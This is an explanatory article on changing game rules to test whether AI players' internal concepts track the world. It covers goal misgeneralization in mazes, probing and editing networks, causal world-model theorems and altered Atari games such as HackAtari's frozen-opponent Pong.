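# Changing the rules of a game to test whether an AI's concepts track the world

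## What does it mean for a game player's concept to track the world?

Researchers sometimes change the rules of a game to find out what an AI player has learned. The player may be a program that plays Atari games from the screen, a neural network that plays chess, or a large language model that reads the rules in English. Good play under the usual rules can come from an internal representation of how the game works, or from relying on cues that happen to correlate with winning. Both can produce exactly the same moves until the rules change, so changing the rules is a way to distinguish them.

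For example, in a very small game, a simulated agent starts in the middle of a corridor of seven squares and steps left or right on each turn. Before each round, the computer picks one end at random and puts a gold coin there, worth one point, always with a red door beside it. After some practice, the agent walks straight to the coin in all of a thousand rounds.

The agent could have learned either "go to the coin" or "go to the red door", because both rules produce the same three steps in every round and earn the same thousand points. It can't have learned "go right", which would fail in about half the rounds. Another million rounds of the same kind would not show which of the two rules it learned, so the experimenter puts the coin at the right end and the door at the left, and watches the agent's first step.

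The door is a *correlate* of the coin, a feature that accompanies the thing of interest under the training rules but need not under others. The corridor with the door at the wrong end is a *rule variant*, a version of a game in which the starting position, the effects of actions, the goal or the notation has been changed but most of the game is the same. The agent has a *tracking concept* of the coin if something inside the agent still follows the coin's position after the door has moved or disappeared. A tracking concept is an internal representation that follows the state of affairs it stands for even when the usual cues are missing or reversed.

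Readers of *Inner Alignment*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, discuss a similar example, in which a maze solver's training mazes all had a red door along the shortest path. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner or usually on a dish. They call a maze "non-distinguishing" if every best way of pursuing the wrong goal (the corner or the dish) is also a best way of pursuing the right one. All thousand practice rounds in the corridor example are non-distinguishing.

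Suppose the agent walks left, to the door. It may have gone there because the door is red or because it is a door, and the variant doesn't separate the two. Experiments comparing colour with shape have had mixed results. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that learned to seek a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents on coloured shapes and found that shape usually outweighed colour.

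### State, consequences and choice

People who say a player "understands" a game often conflate three things. The agent may represent the current state, such as its own position and the coin's. It may represent what actions do, for example that a step left from the fourth square leads to the third and that a step into the end wall doesn't move it. And it may use either kind of representation to choose a move. None of these guarantees the others. An agent could represent the coin's position perfectly but choose its steps based only on the door. It could also play perfectly by following the rule "if the coin is to the right, step right" without representing that a step right moves it to the right.

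The phrase "world model" blurs the distinction because two research communities use it differently. In reinforcement learning, a world model predicts consequences. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines its core as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, a world model is an internal state from which an observer can reconstruct the situation. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) explicitly separates the two senses and adopts the interpretability one for its study of networks that play Othello and its variants. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) does the same and leaves the effects of actions to future research. Finding that a network "has a world model" in the interpretability sense therefore does not show whether the network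 can work out what would happen if it moved.

### Training a player

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. The agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each available action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less. The standard benchmark for many years has been the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games in which the agent receives the screen image and picks joystick actions.

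Other players learn from transcripts. A *transformer*, the kind of network behind large language models, can take a sequence of moves as input and give a probability for every possible next move. Its training data contains only move sequences, with no board and no statement of the rules, so if its internal activity encodes the board, training must have produced that encoding. The same method works for anything that can be written as a sequence of moves. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a string with the origin, the destination and then the turns by compass direction.

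### Reading and editing a network

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the content of a square, from a network's internal activity. It has to be simple, because a powerful enough classifier could work out the board from the move list by itself, and its success would then say little about the network. Li and colleagues make the requirement precise. Let *w* be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into the network's input, *f* the network's computation up to some layer, and φ(*w*) the simplified description of interest, such as the coin's square. The network contains a world model, in the interpretability sense, if some simple function *g* satisfies

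g(f(α(w))) ≈ φ(w).

They also rule out trivial successes by requiring that no equally simple function be able to read φ(*w*) directly from the input or the output. The corridor agent fails the condition on inputs if its input is a plain picture of the corridor, because the coin is already visible in the pixels and we learn nothing new by finding it one layer further in.

Even a good probe doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe reads. To test that, a researcher can make an *intervention*, changing the internal activity and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) give an unusually clear example in *World Modeling in Transformers*, using one of the taxi networks. They first showed that they could read the taxi's position: for 99.6% of intersections, their reading was right at least 90% of the time on rides held back for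 testing. Then they took rides in which the taxi was one move from its destination, subtracted the activity pattern for its actual intersection and added the pattern for a different one, also one move from the destination but in another direction. If the network uses that pattern as the taxi's position, it should now choose the move that would be right from the false location. It did so in 93.0% of 200 test scenes, compared with none without the edit and 8.0% when the edit used patterns for random intersections.

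The same network illustrates the difference between state, consequences and choice. Beckmann and colleagues injected the pattern for an intersection, fed in a move, and looked at which intersection's pattern grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the intersection the move leads to, which is decent evidence that the network represents the effects of turns. They also found a separate internal signal for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still chose legal turns but became very bad at reaching distant destinations.

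### Scoring the play

Whether a move is legal depends only on the rules, but to measure how good a chess move is, researchers usually use an engine, a program such as Stockfish that searches many moves ahead and scores each position, commonly in units of a pawn. They compare the engine's score after the move with its score after the move it ranks highest. These grades are valid only under the rules built into the engine, so grading moves in a chess variant requires an engine that plays that variant.

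For overall strength the usual measure is the *Elo rating*, which turns results between pairs of players into one number for each player. If players A and B have ratings R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub>, the system expects A to score

1 / (1 + 10^((R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. The number is relative to a pool of opponents and to the rules they played under. Nothing in the arithmetic requires games, though. Brown and Young put their maze agents in front of two objects at a time, treated each choice as a match between the objects, and computed Elo-type scores for what the agents "preferred". The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation.

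### Why good play under the old rules settles so little

Researchers have usually trained and tested Atari agents in the same game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) object that this hides shortcuts, and cite agents that play Pong by watching the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is. The objection applies to strong agents too, since an agent could also get a perfect score in the corridor by following the door.

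High rates of legal play are no better as evidence, because a program can achieve them without any information about the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, where play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random would choose legally in more than 99% of board states, because a column becomes illegal only once it is full. Their taxi networks, trained on either shortest routes or random wanderings, also predicted legal turns nearly 100% of the time. The researchers then forced detours by replacing proposed turns with random legal ones half the time. The network trained on wanderings still completed 97% of its rides without an illegal turn, while the one trained on shortest routes completed none.

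A few revealing rounds in training may not be enough either. Suppose the door is at the wrong end in one practice round in a hundred. An agent that always follows the door then averages 0.99 points instead of 1, and a training process that stops slightly short of perfection can easily leave that agent unchanged. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this and find the same effect in experiments. Standard training produced corner-seeking mice until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in 1% of mazes was enough. The threshold evidently depends on which feature the cheese is correlated with.

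*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) describes a subtler case. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that aims to press the button and an agent that aims to light the lamp behave identically. The training data distinguish the two goals, since the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, but training that selects agents only by their behaviour cannot favour either agent.

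A network's failure under changed conditions needs to be interpreted as carefully as its success, because it can reveal a real weakness but suggest the wrong explanation for it. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the routes of the network trained on random wanderings, they got impossible streets and flyovers, and concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the map of Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues later examined the inside of that network and found a highly accurate map, but the network had trouble keeping track of its position. On long rides still far from the destination, which hardly occur in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can take over. When they strengthened the correct signal throughout, the share of test rides free of illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

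### Tracking what, and under which changes?

The maze experiments mostly show concepts that track the world in some situations but not others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested individual trained mice by moving the cheese through 122 positions while keeping the walls fixed. Better training methods, and more revealing mazes in training, increased the number of positions from which a mouse would fetch the cheese. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents kept heading for the usual corner even when training scattered the reward around it, and stopped only when the scatter was quite wide. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) looks inside a network of this type and finds several goals, each active in some contexts, rather than a single goal of "cheese" or "corner".

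Representations of how a world works also differ in which questions they can be used to answer. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, using the solar system as an example. A look-up table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map shows which planet is nearest the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be relative to each other at another time. A gravitational simulator can be used to work out what would happen if the sun were heavier. A player with a map-level representation of a game might cope with a strange starting position but fail as soon as a piece moves in a new way.

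Li and colleagues allow for this with the notion of a *local* world model, which works only for some of the world's states, and they suspect that general-purpose systems have only local models. So the claim that a concept "tracks the world" is incomplete unless it specifies the concept and the range of changes. For example, an experimenter can quickly check the claim that an agent tracks the coin when the door moves, but that claim doesn't cover what the agent would do if the coin were silver.

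## When does a rule change reveal what an agent has learned?

A rule change is informative only if the competing explanations of an agent's play predict different moves under the new rules. If the experimenter lengthens the corridor from seven squares to nine and leaves the red door next to the coin, an agent that follows the door will still collect every point.

Before running the test, the experimenter has to work out what an agent whose concept tracks the world would do differently under the new rules, and what it would do the same.

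### Five kinds of rule change

| What changes | Example in the corridor | What the agent should keep | What it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | The coin and the door start at opposite ends | What each step does, and the goal | Its route |
| Effects of actions | The "left" button moves the agent right, and vice versa | Where the coin is, and the goal | What it expects each button to do, and so which one it presses |
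| Goal | The coin costs a point and the door earns one | Where things are, and what each step does | Which end it walks to |
| Notation only | The square numbers run from right to left | The situation, the goal and the move itself | How it reads positions and writes moves |
| Simplification | There is no door | Everything it needs to reach the coin | Nothing, though the task may be easier |

The table is based on the assumption that a good agent can change one piece of its knowledge and leave the rest alone. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) gives the usual reason for expecting this, which is that if a change affects only a few of the mechanisms in the environment, an agent with a causal model needs to update only its model of those few.

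Researchers need to take particular care with goal changes when they look inside the network. If the goal moves from the coin to the door, the representation of where the coin is should stay the same, but anything that represents "this is going well" should now respond to the door. If a probe's reading changes, researchers need to know which of these it measured before they can decide whether the change is a failure.

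Simplification overlaps with the other kinds of change, since removing an object also changes the starting position. It has its own row because it addresses the obvious objection that the agent did badly because the new game was harder. Blüml and colleagues use simplified Atari games for this reason.

### Stated and undisclosed rules

A language model can read a new rule in its instructions, but an Atari agent usually has to notice the change on the screen or from the results of its own actions. In the corridor, it can see that the door has moved before it takes a step, and it can discover that the buttons are reversed by pressing one. But if touching the coin now loses the agent a point and nothing on the screen shows this, walking to the coin is still sensible. In a *zero-shot* test, with no further training under the new rules, the agent may never receive the reward signal that would correct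 it, and we can't blame it for missing a goal it had no way to discover.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a limit on what past behaviour can reveal. It assumes that an agent picks whatever its internal causal model rates as best, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of decisions in the training environment. If the agent then learns that something has changed but not what, an observer who knows all about its past behaviour still can't rule out any decision it might make. According to *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), an agent in an unknown environment has to track how likely each set of rules is, as well as each possible state. A fair test with an undisclosed rule therefore gives the agent a chance to gather evidence and scores the later rounds separately. If the agent never investigates,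 that shows a weakness in exploring, not necessarily in its concepts.

### Three hypotheses and some arithmetic

Suppose the experimenter states the new rule clearly and then shows the agent a series of positions. In some of them, the best move under the old rules is still good. Others contain a *prior conflict*, meaning that the best move under the familiar rules is a bad one under the new rules. Here are three hypotheses about the agent:

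- Tracking: it represents what matters under the new rules and uses that to choose.
- Correlate: it learned only a feature that went with success under the old rules.
- Habit: it represents what matters, but habits from the old game choose the move.

The probabilities below are illustrative, not measurements. The last two columns assume that the hypotheses start out equally likely.

| Hypothesis | Chance of a good move where the rules agree | Chance of a good move where they conflict | Probability of the hypothesis after one good move in a conflict | Probability after one bad move in a conflict |
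|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 0.9 | 0.8 | 62% | 12% |
| Correlate | 0.9 | 0.2 | 15% | 47% |
| Habit | 0.9 | 0.3 | 23% | 41% |

Moves in positions where the rules agree don't change the odds between the three hypotheses. A hundred good moves in a row, for example, have a probability of 0.9<sup>100</sup> under each. In a conflict position, one good move favours tracking over the correlate by 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. Three in a row favour it by 64 to 1, provided the positions are different enough to count as independent.

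Failure is much less helpful. A bad move in a conflict position counts heavily against tracking, but it favours the correlate over habit by only 0.8 to 0.7, or about 1.14 to 1. If tracking is true, reaching odds of 20 to 1 over the correlate takes about four conflict positions on average, compared with about 116 to reach the same odds for the correlate over habit if the correlate hypothesis is true. The figure of 116 assumes the researcher knows the rates of 0.2 and 0.3 in advance. If the habits were slightly stronger, so that the habit-driven agent also made a good move 20% of the time, no number of conflict positions would distinguish the correlate from habit.

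Only one of these two failing agents has the concept, and the researcher has to look inside them to find out which. Suppose a probe reads the relevant fact correctly in 90% of conflict positions if the agent represents it, and in 50% if it doesn't. If the agent is in fact acting from habit, about eight positions would be enough, on average, to reach 20 to 1 in favour of habit.

### Combining behaviour with internal readings

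| | Internal reading survives the change | Internal reading fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good play survives | Good evidence of a tracking concept, especially if editing it changes the move as predicted | The agent may encode the fact differently under the new rules, the probe may have read a correlate, or the variant may not need the concept |
| Good play fails | The agent may represent the fact but choose by habit or plan badly, or its choice may depend on something else | The agent may have learned only a correlate, may not have taken in the rule, or may lose track in unfamiliar positions |

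Behavioural tests miss the case in the bottom-left cell. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models*, an agent could learn how its environment works and still fail because of planning errors. A probe might then find knowledge that doesn't show in the agent's choices.

They are more sceptical about edits to a network's internal activity. They argue that expecting an agent to respond sensibly when someone edits its picture of the world already assumes that it has a causal model, so using such edits to establish that it has one risks circular reasoning. This objection seems too strong, because researchers measure the response and the experiment can fail. For example, the edits that Beckmann and colleagues made to the taxi network could have left its moves unchanged.

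### Controls

A drop in performance means little if the new game is simply harder. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) attributes a language model's drop on an altered task to overfitting only if both versions are similarly hard. Difficulty is hard to judge from the rules alone, so a human baseline helps. If people who know the old game read the new rule and play almost as well as before, the new game probably isn't much harder. The agent's drop isn't very surprising if they also play much worse. But people bring a lot of knowledge from outside the game, so they are an imperfect comparison for an agent trained only on the game.

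The agent may also fail because it never understood the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues add much simpler questions whose answers differ under the old and new rules.

Ordinary play may contain few conflict positions. If the rules conflict in one position in ten, the probabilities above give average scores of 89% for tracking, 84% for habit and 83% for the correlate, and an experimenter could easily dismiss the difference as noise. Experimenters can address this by selecting conflict positions deliberately, as Co and Konuganti do in *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, which compares play on the same positions under both sets of rules.

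*Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) describes a model trained on pairs of situations that differ in a single condition, such as whether an exception applies, so that the correct action flips. On new pairs, the model chose the correct action in both situations 98.7% of the time, compared with 30% for the baseline. The researchers still did not call this rule-following, because the model could have learned a pattern of decisions without using the rule it was given. They had not yet run the control they consider decisive, which is to keep the facts and options fixed, change only the stated rule, and compare the results with versions where the rule is missing or shuffled.

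The judge of the moves should also be independent of the player. In a board game, the judge can be an engine that plays by the new rules. Open-ended answers often need another language model as judge, and that model may share the player's blind spots or favour models from its own family. *The Illusion of What If* (2026), a study of how language models reason about hypothetical changes, scored all six leading models again with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, to check for family bias.

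### When good behaviour is enough

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, show that under idealised conditions, good behaviour across a rich enough set of rule changes is sufficient to prove that an agent has learned how the world works.

Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal network. It consists of variables, arrows from each variable to the ones it directly influences, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent makes a decision and receives a payoff. A rule change is a *shift* in one or more of the environment's variables. A shift is *local* if it changes a variable by a fixed recipe that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example "put the coin on the left" or "move the coin two squares along". They also allow mixtures, where one shift happens with probability *q* and another with probability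 1 − *q*.

The agent's *regret* under a shift σ is the expected payoff it misses by not using the best policy:

regret(σ) = E[payoff of the best policy under σ] − E[payoff of the agent's policy under σ].

If the regret is zero for every mixture of local shifts, the agent's policies determine the whole causal network upstream of the payoff, including which variables influence which and with what probabilities. If the regret is always at most a small amount δ, the policies determine an approximate network, which may lack some weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

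The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't influence the environment variables that affect the payoff. This is true of labelling photographs but false in nearly every game.
- The best policy depends on the environment. If one policy were best everywhere, an agent could be perfectly robust without learning anything.
- The researcher knows the payoff function and which variables make up the environment, including all common causes.
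- The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- The probabilities and payoffs aren't finely balanced in a way that hides a cause. Such cases exist, but they have measure zero, so a smooth random choice of environment would land on one with probability zero.

Real players have to detect changes for themselves, and *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises the fourth assumption, that the agent knows the shift, as unnatural. Richens and Everitt answer that knowing the shift only makes the task easier. An agent that copes without this information could also cope with it, by ignoring it, so the harder task requires at least the knowledge that the easier one does.

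The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In a version of the corridor, the agent calls "left" or "right" instead of walking. It makes the call before the computer places the coin, and earns a point if the call is correct. A lever on the wall may influence where the coin goes. When the lever is down, the coin goes left with a probability *p* that the researcher doesn't know.

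The researcher tells the agent that with probability *q* the lever will be down and the computer will place the coin as usual, and that otherwise the coin will go right regardless. Calling "left" then earns *qp* points on average, and calling "right" earns 1 − *qp*. An agent with no regret calls "left" if *qp* is more than one half and "right" if it is less, so it switches at

*q*\* = 1 / (2*p*).

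The researcher tries many values of *q* and finds that the call switches at 5/7. The researcher can therefore infer from the agent's choices that *p* is 0.7, even though the agent has never reported a probability.

These numbers come from *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). (The paper defines the payoff as a logical AND, but its arithmetic fits a reward for a correct match.) With the lever up, the corresponding probability is 0.1. The researcher can find it in the same way, by mixing in a shift that always puts the coin on the left. Since 0.7 and 0.1 are different, the lever must influence the coin. The general proof repeats this procedure, working backwards from the payoff's direct causes to their causes, until it has recovered everything upstream of the payoff.

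### Extensions of the theorem

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment was the biggest obstacle to applying the theorem to games. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* and show how to apply their results to sequences of decisions where the agent sees only part of the state.

Richens and colleagues vary the goal instead of the environment. Their agent has to achieve sequences of up to *n* subgoals, and its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, a researcher can calculate an estimate *P̂* from the agent's choices alone, with

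|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for sequences of 51 subgoals and about 0.03 for sequences of 501. The formula gives no bound for *n* = 1. The paper proves that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can behave perfectly without its policy containing any information about these probabilities, so this limit isn't specific to the method.

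The paper also finds that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with a changed environment than with a changed goal. Suppose a lever and a lamp always change together. An agent can plan for any goal involving them without knowing which one controls the other, but it needs to know once someone holds the lever still. Changing the goal of a game is therefore a weaker test of causal knowledge than changing how the game works.

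Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes the requirements further by allowing agents to choose at random, see only part of the state and fail badly on some tasks, as long as their average regret is low. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the work on goals to agents with incomplete information.

All these results concern what a researcher could infer from an agent's choices. The Alignment Forum post argues that calling this a "world model" is misleading because the phrase suggests a component that the agent consults when it decides. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't show how the agent uses the model, or even that it plans with it. The theorems give a reason to expect a causal model in a sufficiently robust agent, but researchers still need to probe and edit the agent's internals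 to find where the model is and what it does.

### Why a few variants are not enough

An agent that passes five or even fifty rule variants hasn't met the theorem's condition, which covers every mixture of local shifts to every variable in the environment. In the lever example, the researcher found the value 0.7 by trying many values of *q*. A single test with the lever down would have shown only that the agent calls "left", which implies that *p* is at least one half.

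Bellot and colleagues show that two AIs can behave identically in training and then make different choices when the rules change. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the patient's blood pressure also affects recovery. In training, the first treatment works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. Then the AI has to treat patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at one level. The paper constructs two internal models that agree exactly on everything observable in training but differ on these new patients. Under one model, the first treatment will work for 20% of them and the second for 80%, so an AI with that model would choose the second. Under the other, the first will work for 80% and the second for 40%, so the AI would choose the first.

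Bellot and colleagues also prove that testing the agent in more environments narrows the range of models that fit its behaviour. But the choice of environments matters. Nayebi excludes sets of tests where nearly every question is a coin flip or where the same answer is almost always correct, since an agent could do well on those by giving one fixed answer, without representing anything.

### What never affected the reward

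An agent has no reason to model things that never made a difference to its reward. Even with the full set of shifts, Richens and Everitt recover only the part of the network upstream of the payoff. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats such gaps as normal, because a model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Suppose every practice round in the corridor ends at the coin, and a new variant lets the agent go through the door into a second corridor. If the agent bumps into the door frame a few times, that doesn't show it has a false concept of doors, because it never had any reason to learn how they work.

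This objection has less force against the original test. The coin affected the reward in every practice round, so the agent had a reason to find it. But the difference between the coin and the door never affected the reward, so training gave the agent no reason to prefer either cue. If the agent walks to the door when the two are apart, that still shows which cue it learned, but not that agents of this kind are unable to track coins. To test that, the experimenter would have to separate the coin and the door in some practice rounds, train the agent again, and then try an arrangement it has never seen.

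## What happens to trained agents when an Atari game is altered?

In Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth. A miss gives the other side a point, and the first side to reach 21 wins. The final score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. The game's program controls the opponent's paddle, moving it up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always at about the same height as the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height by looking at either one.

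Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered that trained agents were using the paddle. When they hid the opponent but left it in play, agents that had been scoring highly could no longer catch the ball. They also tried leaving the opponent visible and making it stand still after each return. The agent then fails as follows:

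1. The opponent hits the ball towards the agent. Normally its paddle would keep moving up or down with the ball, but now it stops.
2. The ball travels at an angle, so its height changes on the way and the frozen paddle no longer shows where it is.
3. The agent goes to the height that the paddle suggests, and misses.

A player who watches the ball should find this version easier, because the opponent starts late for its next return.

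In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) measured how freezing the opponent in Pong affects agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. These agents averaged 16.0 in normal Pong but −12.6 against the frozen opponent, where random play scores about −20. Agents trained on the frozen-opponent version from the start reached 18.1, so PPO can learn the altered game.

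Importance maps had not revealed the problem. They show which parts of the screen most affect an agent's choice of action, but not how the agent uses those parts. For Pong agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed sensible because a good player would watch the ball and try to hit it past the opponent. But the opponent's paddle would be highlighted whether the agent was aiming past it or using it to find the ball.

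The 2024 study that found the shortcut also introduced the SCoBot, a type of agent whose decisions people can inspect. A SCoBot starts from a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and colours. It then computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and a small network learns to choose actions from these relations. The researchers convert the network into a readable decision tree, and they can also delete inputs. When they stopped the agent from using the distance to the opponent's paddle, it had to rely on the ball, and this corrected the failure. The repair is evidence that the failure came from relying on that distance, which a low score alone can't show.

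### Altering a game without its source code

The source code of the Atari games is proprietary, so researchers can't simply rewrite a rule. Witty and colleagues (2018) described an early solution in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote their own adjustable simulator of Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player covers a grid while avoiding enemies. The simulator could produce "unreachable" states, which an agent could never reach by playing the ordinary game. They presented it as a proof of concept for the kind of environment researchers would need to train general agents.

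HackAtari edits the original game's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Other edits are harder to work out. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50, but the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step, so only a change to cell 21 has any effect. To freeze the opponent, HackAtari compares the ball's current and previous positions and, while the ball is moving towards the agent, keeps writing the opponent's old height back into memory.

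This method can change only what the game keeps in memory. In Kangaroo, for example, HackAtari can remove the monkeys but can't move the ladders. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by rebuilding more than 45 games from scratch. Researchers can then move the ladders, replace the images or change what earns points, but the rebuilt games may differ from the originals in small details of timing and collisions.

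### Agents and people on the same variants

Blüml and colleagues used HackAtari to test six algorithms that learn from the screen image. Four of them (DQN, MDQN, C51 and i-DQN) estimate how much reward each action will bring, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. All agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, or about 900 hours of play at normal speed. They then played the variants without further training, for 30 episodes per version.

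The study covers 17 games, though C51 agents were available for only 12. The paper's main text gives the number of variations as 30 in one place and 32 in another. The appendix lists 32, one to four per game.

To compare games with very different scoring systems, the study uses a human-normalised score,

(*A* − *R*) / |*H* − *R*|,

where *A* is the agent's score, *R* is the score of random play and *H* is the score of a professional games tester. In Pong, the tester scored 14.6 and random play gets −20.6. PPO's 18 in the normal game therefore becomes 1.10, and its −15 against the frozen opponent becomes 0.16. No professional played the variants, so *H* always comes from the original game.

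By this measure, all the algorithms did significantly worse on the variants as a whole. IMPALA remained above the professional level on average. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at 20%.

Blüml and colleagues also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variant each. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, but the paper also gives a figure of 134 participants. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then spent 15 minutes playing it for a score and another 15 minutes playing its variant. They earned £7, plus up to £3 depending on their scores.

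People improved markedly on 11 of the 15 games and somewhat on two more. They did slightly worse on BankHeist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the other screen-based algorithms did worse still. SCoBots lost less than 30% on nine. These are some of the raw scores, with the original game first and the variant second:

| Variant | PPO | IMPALA | People | Random play in the variant |
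|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 | −21 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 | 1 |
| Boxing, agent's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 | 1 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | 0 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 | 0 |
| BankHeist, two extra police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 | 0 |
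| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 | 202 |

The percentages measure relative change after the random score is subtracted from each result, so they can hide how well anyone is playing. In Pong, people's scores rose by 55% and PPO's fell by 85% on this measure. Yet people still lost heavily to the frozen opponent, and their average of −12 was not much better than PPO's −15. On the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, MDQN lost a much larger share of its original score than people did, but its score of 1,412 was still about twice theirs.

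Subtracting the random score can turn a gain into a loss. In a version of Bowling with only two pins, IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, but random play scores about 90 in that version, so the formula gives a loss of more than half.

The human study also gave people some advantages. They always played the variant last, after at least 25 minutes with the original, and no comparison group played the original throughout, so some of the improvement may just be practice. People could also learn during their 15 minutes on the variant, while the agents could not. They may even have known what had changed. The consent form mentions "unknown changes", but a sample information page for Freeway tells the player that all the cars have stopped. These advantages probably don't explain the largest differences, because someone who has played Freeway for half an hour needs little practice or advice to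 cross a road where nothing is moving.

### Does a drop in score mean the agent learned a shortcut?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning agents consistently learn shortcuts, mainly because the agents failed even on simplifications, which they define as changes that don't make people perform worse. By that definition, the Ms. Pac-Man variant isn't a simplification, and the BankHeist variant may not be. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people may have done worse on the Ms. Pac-Man variant because they were tired or had fitted their strategies to the old maze. In the other 13 games, extra difficulty probably doesn't explain the agents' failures, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

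An agent may do badly in an altered game because it fails to recognise the objects, even if it knows what to do. Colour changes are the best test of this because they don't affect the rules or the available points. In Boxing, all six algorithms scored between 77 and 99 normally and between −7 and −1 when their own boxer was red. In Breakout, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball were red, but red bricks did not lower it. These are serious failures of recognition, but they are little evidence of whether the agents understand boxing. The usual preprocessing also converts the screen to greyscale, so a recoloured object may be harder for an agent to distinguish from the background than it is for a person.

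Agents are much less sensitive to colour changes when their input shows objects instead of pixels. Blüml and colleagues tested PPO agents whose input was a mask showing only where the objects were. Changing the colours hardly affected their scores, which stayed at 96 in Boxing and went from 259 to 256 in Breakout. Changes to the gameplay still affected them. In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving blocks of ice, and the variant lines the blocks up and stops them. The mask agent's score fell from 290 to 4, while people's rose from 1,373 to 7,540. Unfamiliar colours can't explain the agent's drop, but unfamiliar positions might, because the arrangement of the objects was also new to it.

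The same mask agents scored 12 against the frozen Pong opponent, down from 19. IMPALA, which uses pixels, dropped only from 9 to 6. An agent can therefore learn Pong without depending strongly on the opponent's paddle, even though the paddle is just as good a cue for these agents.

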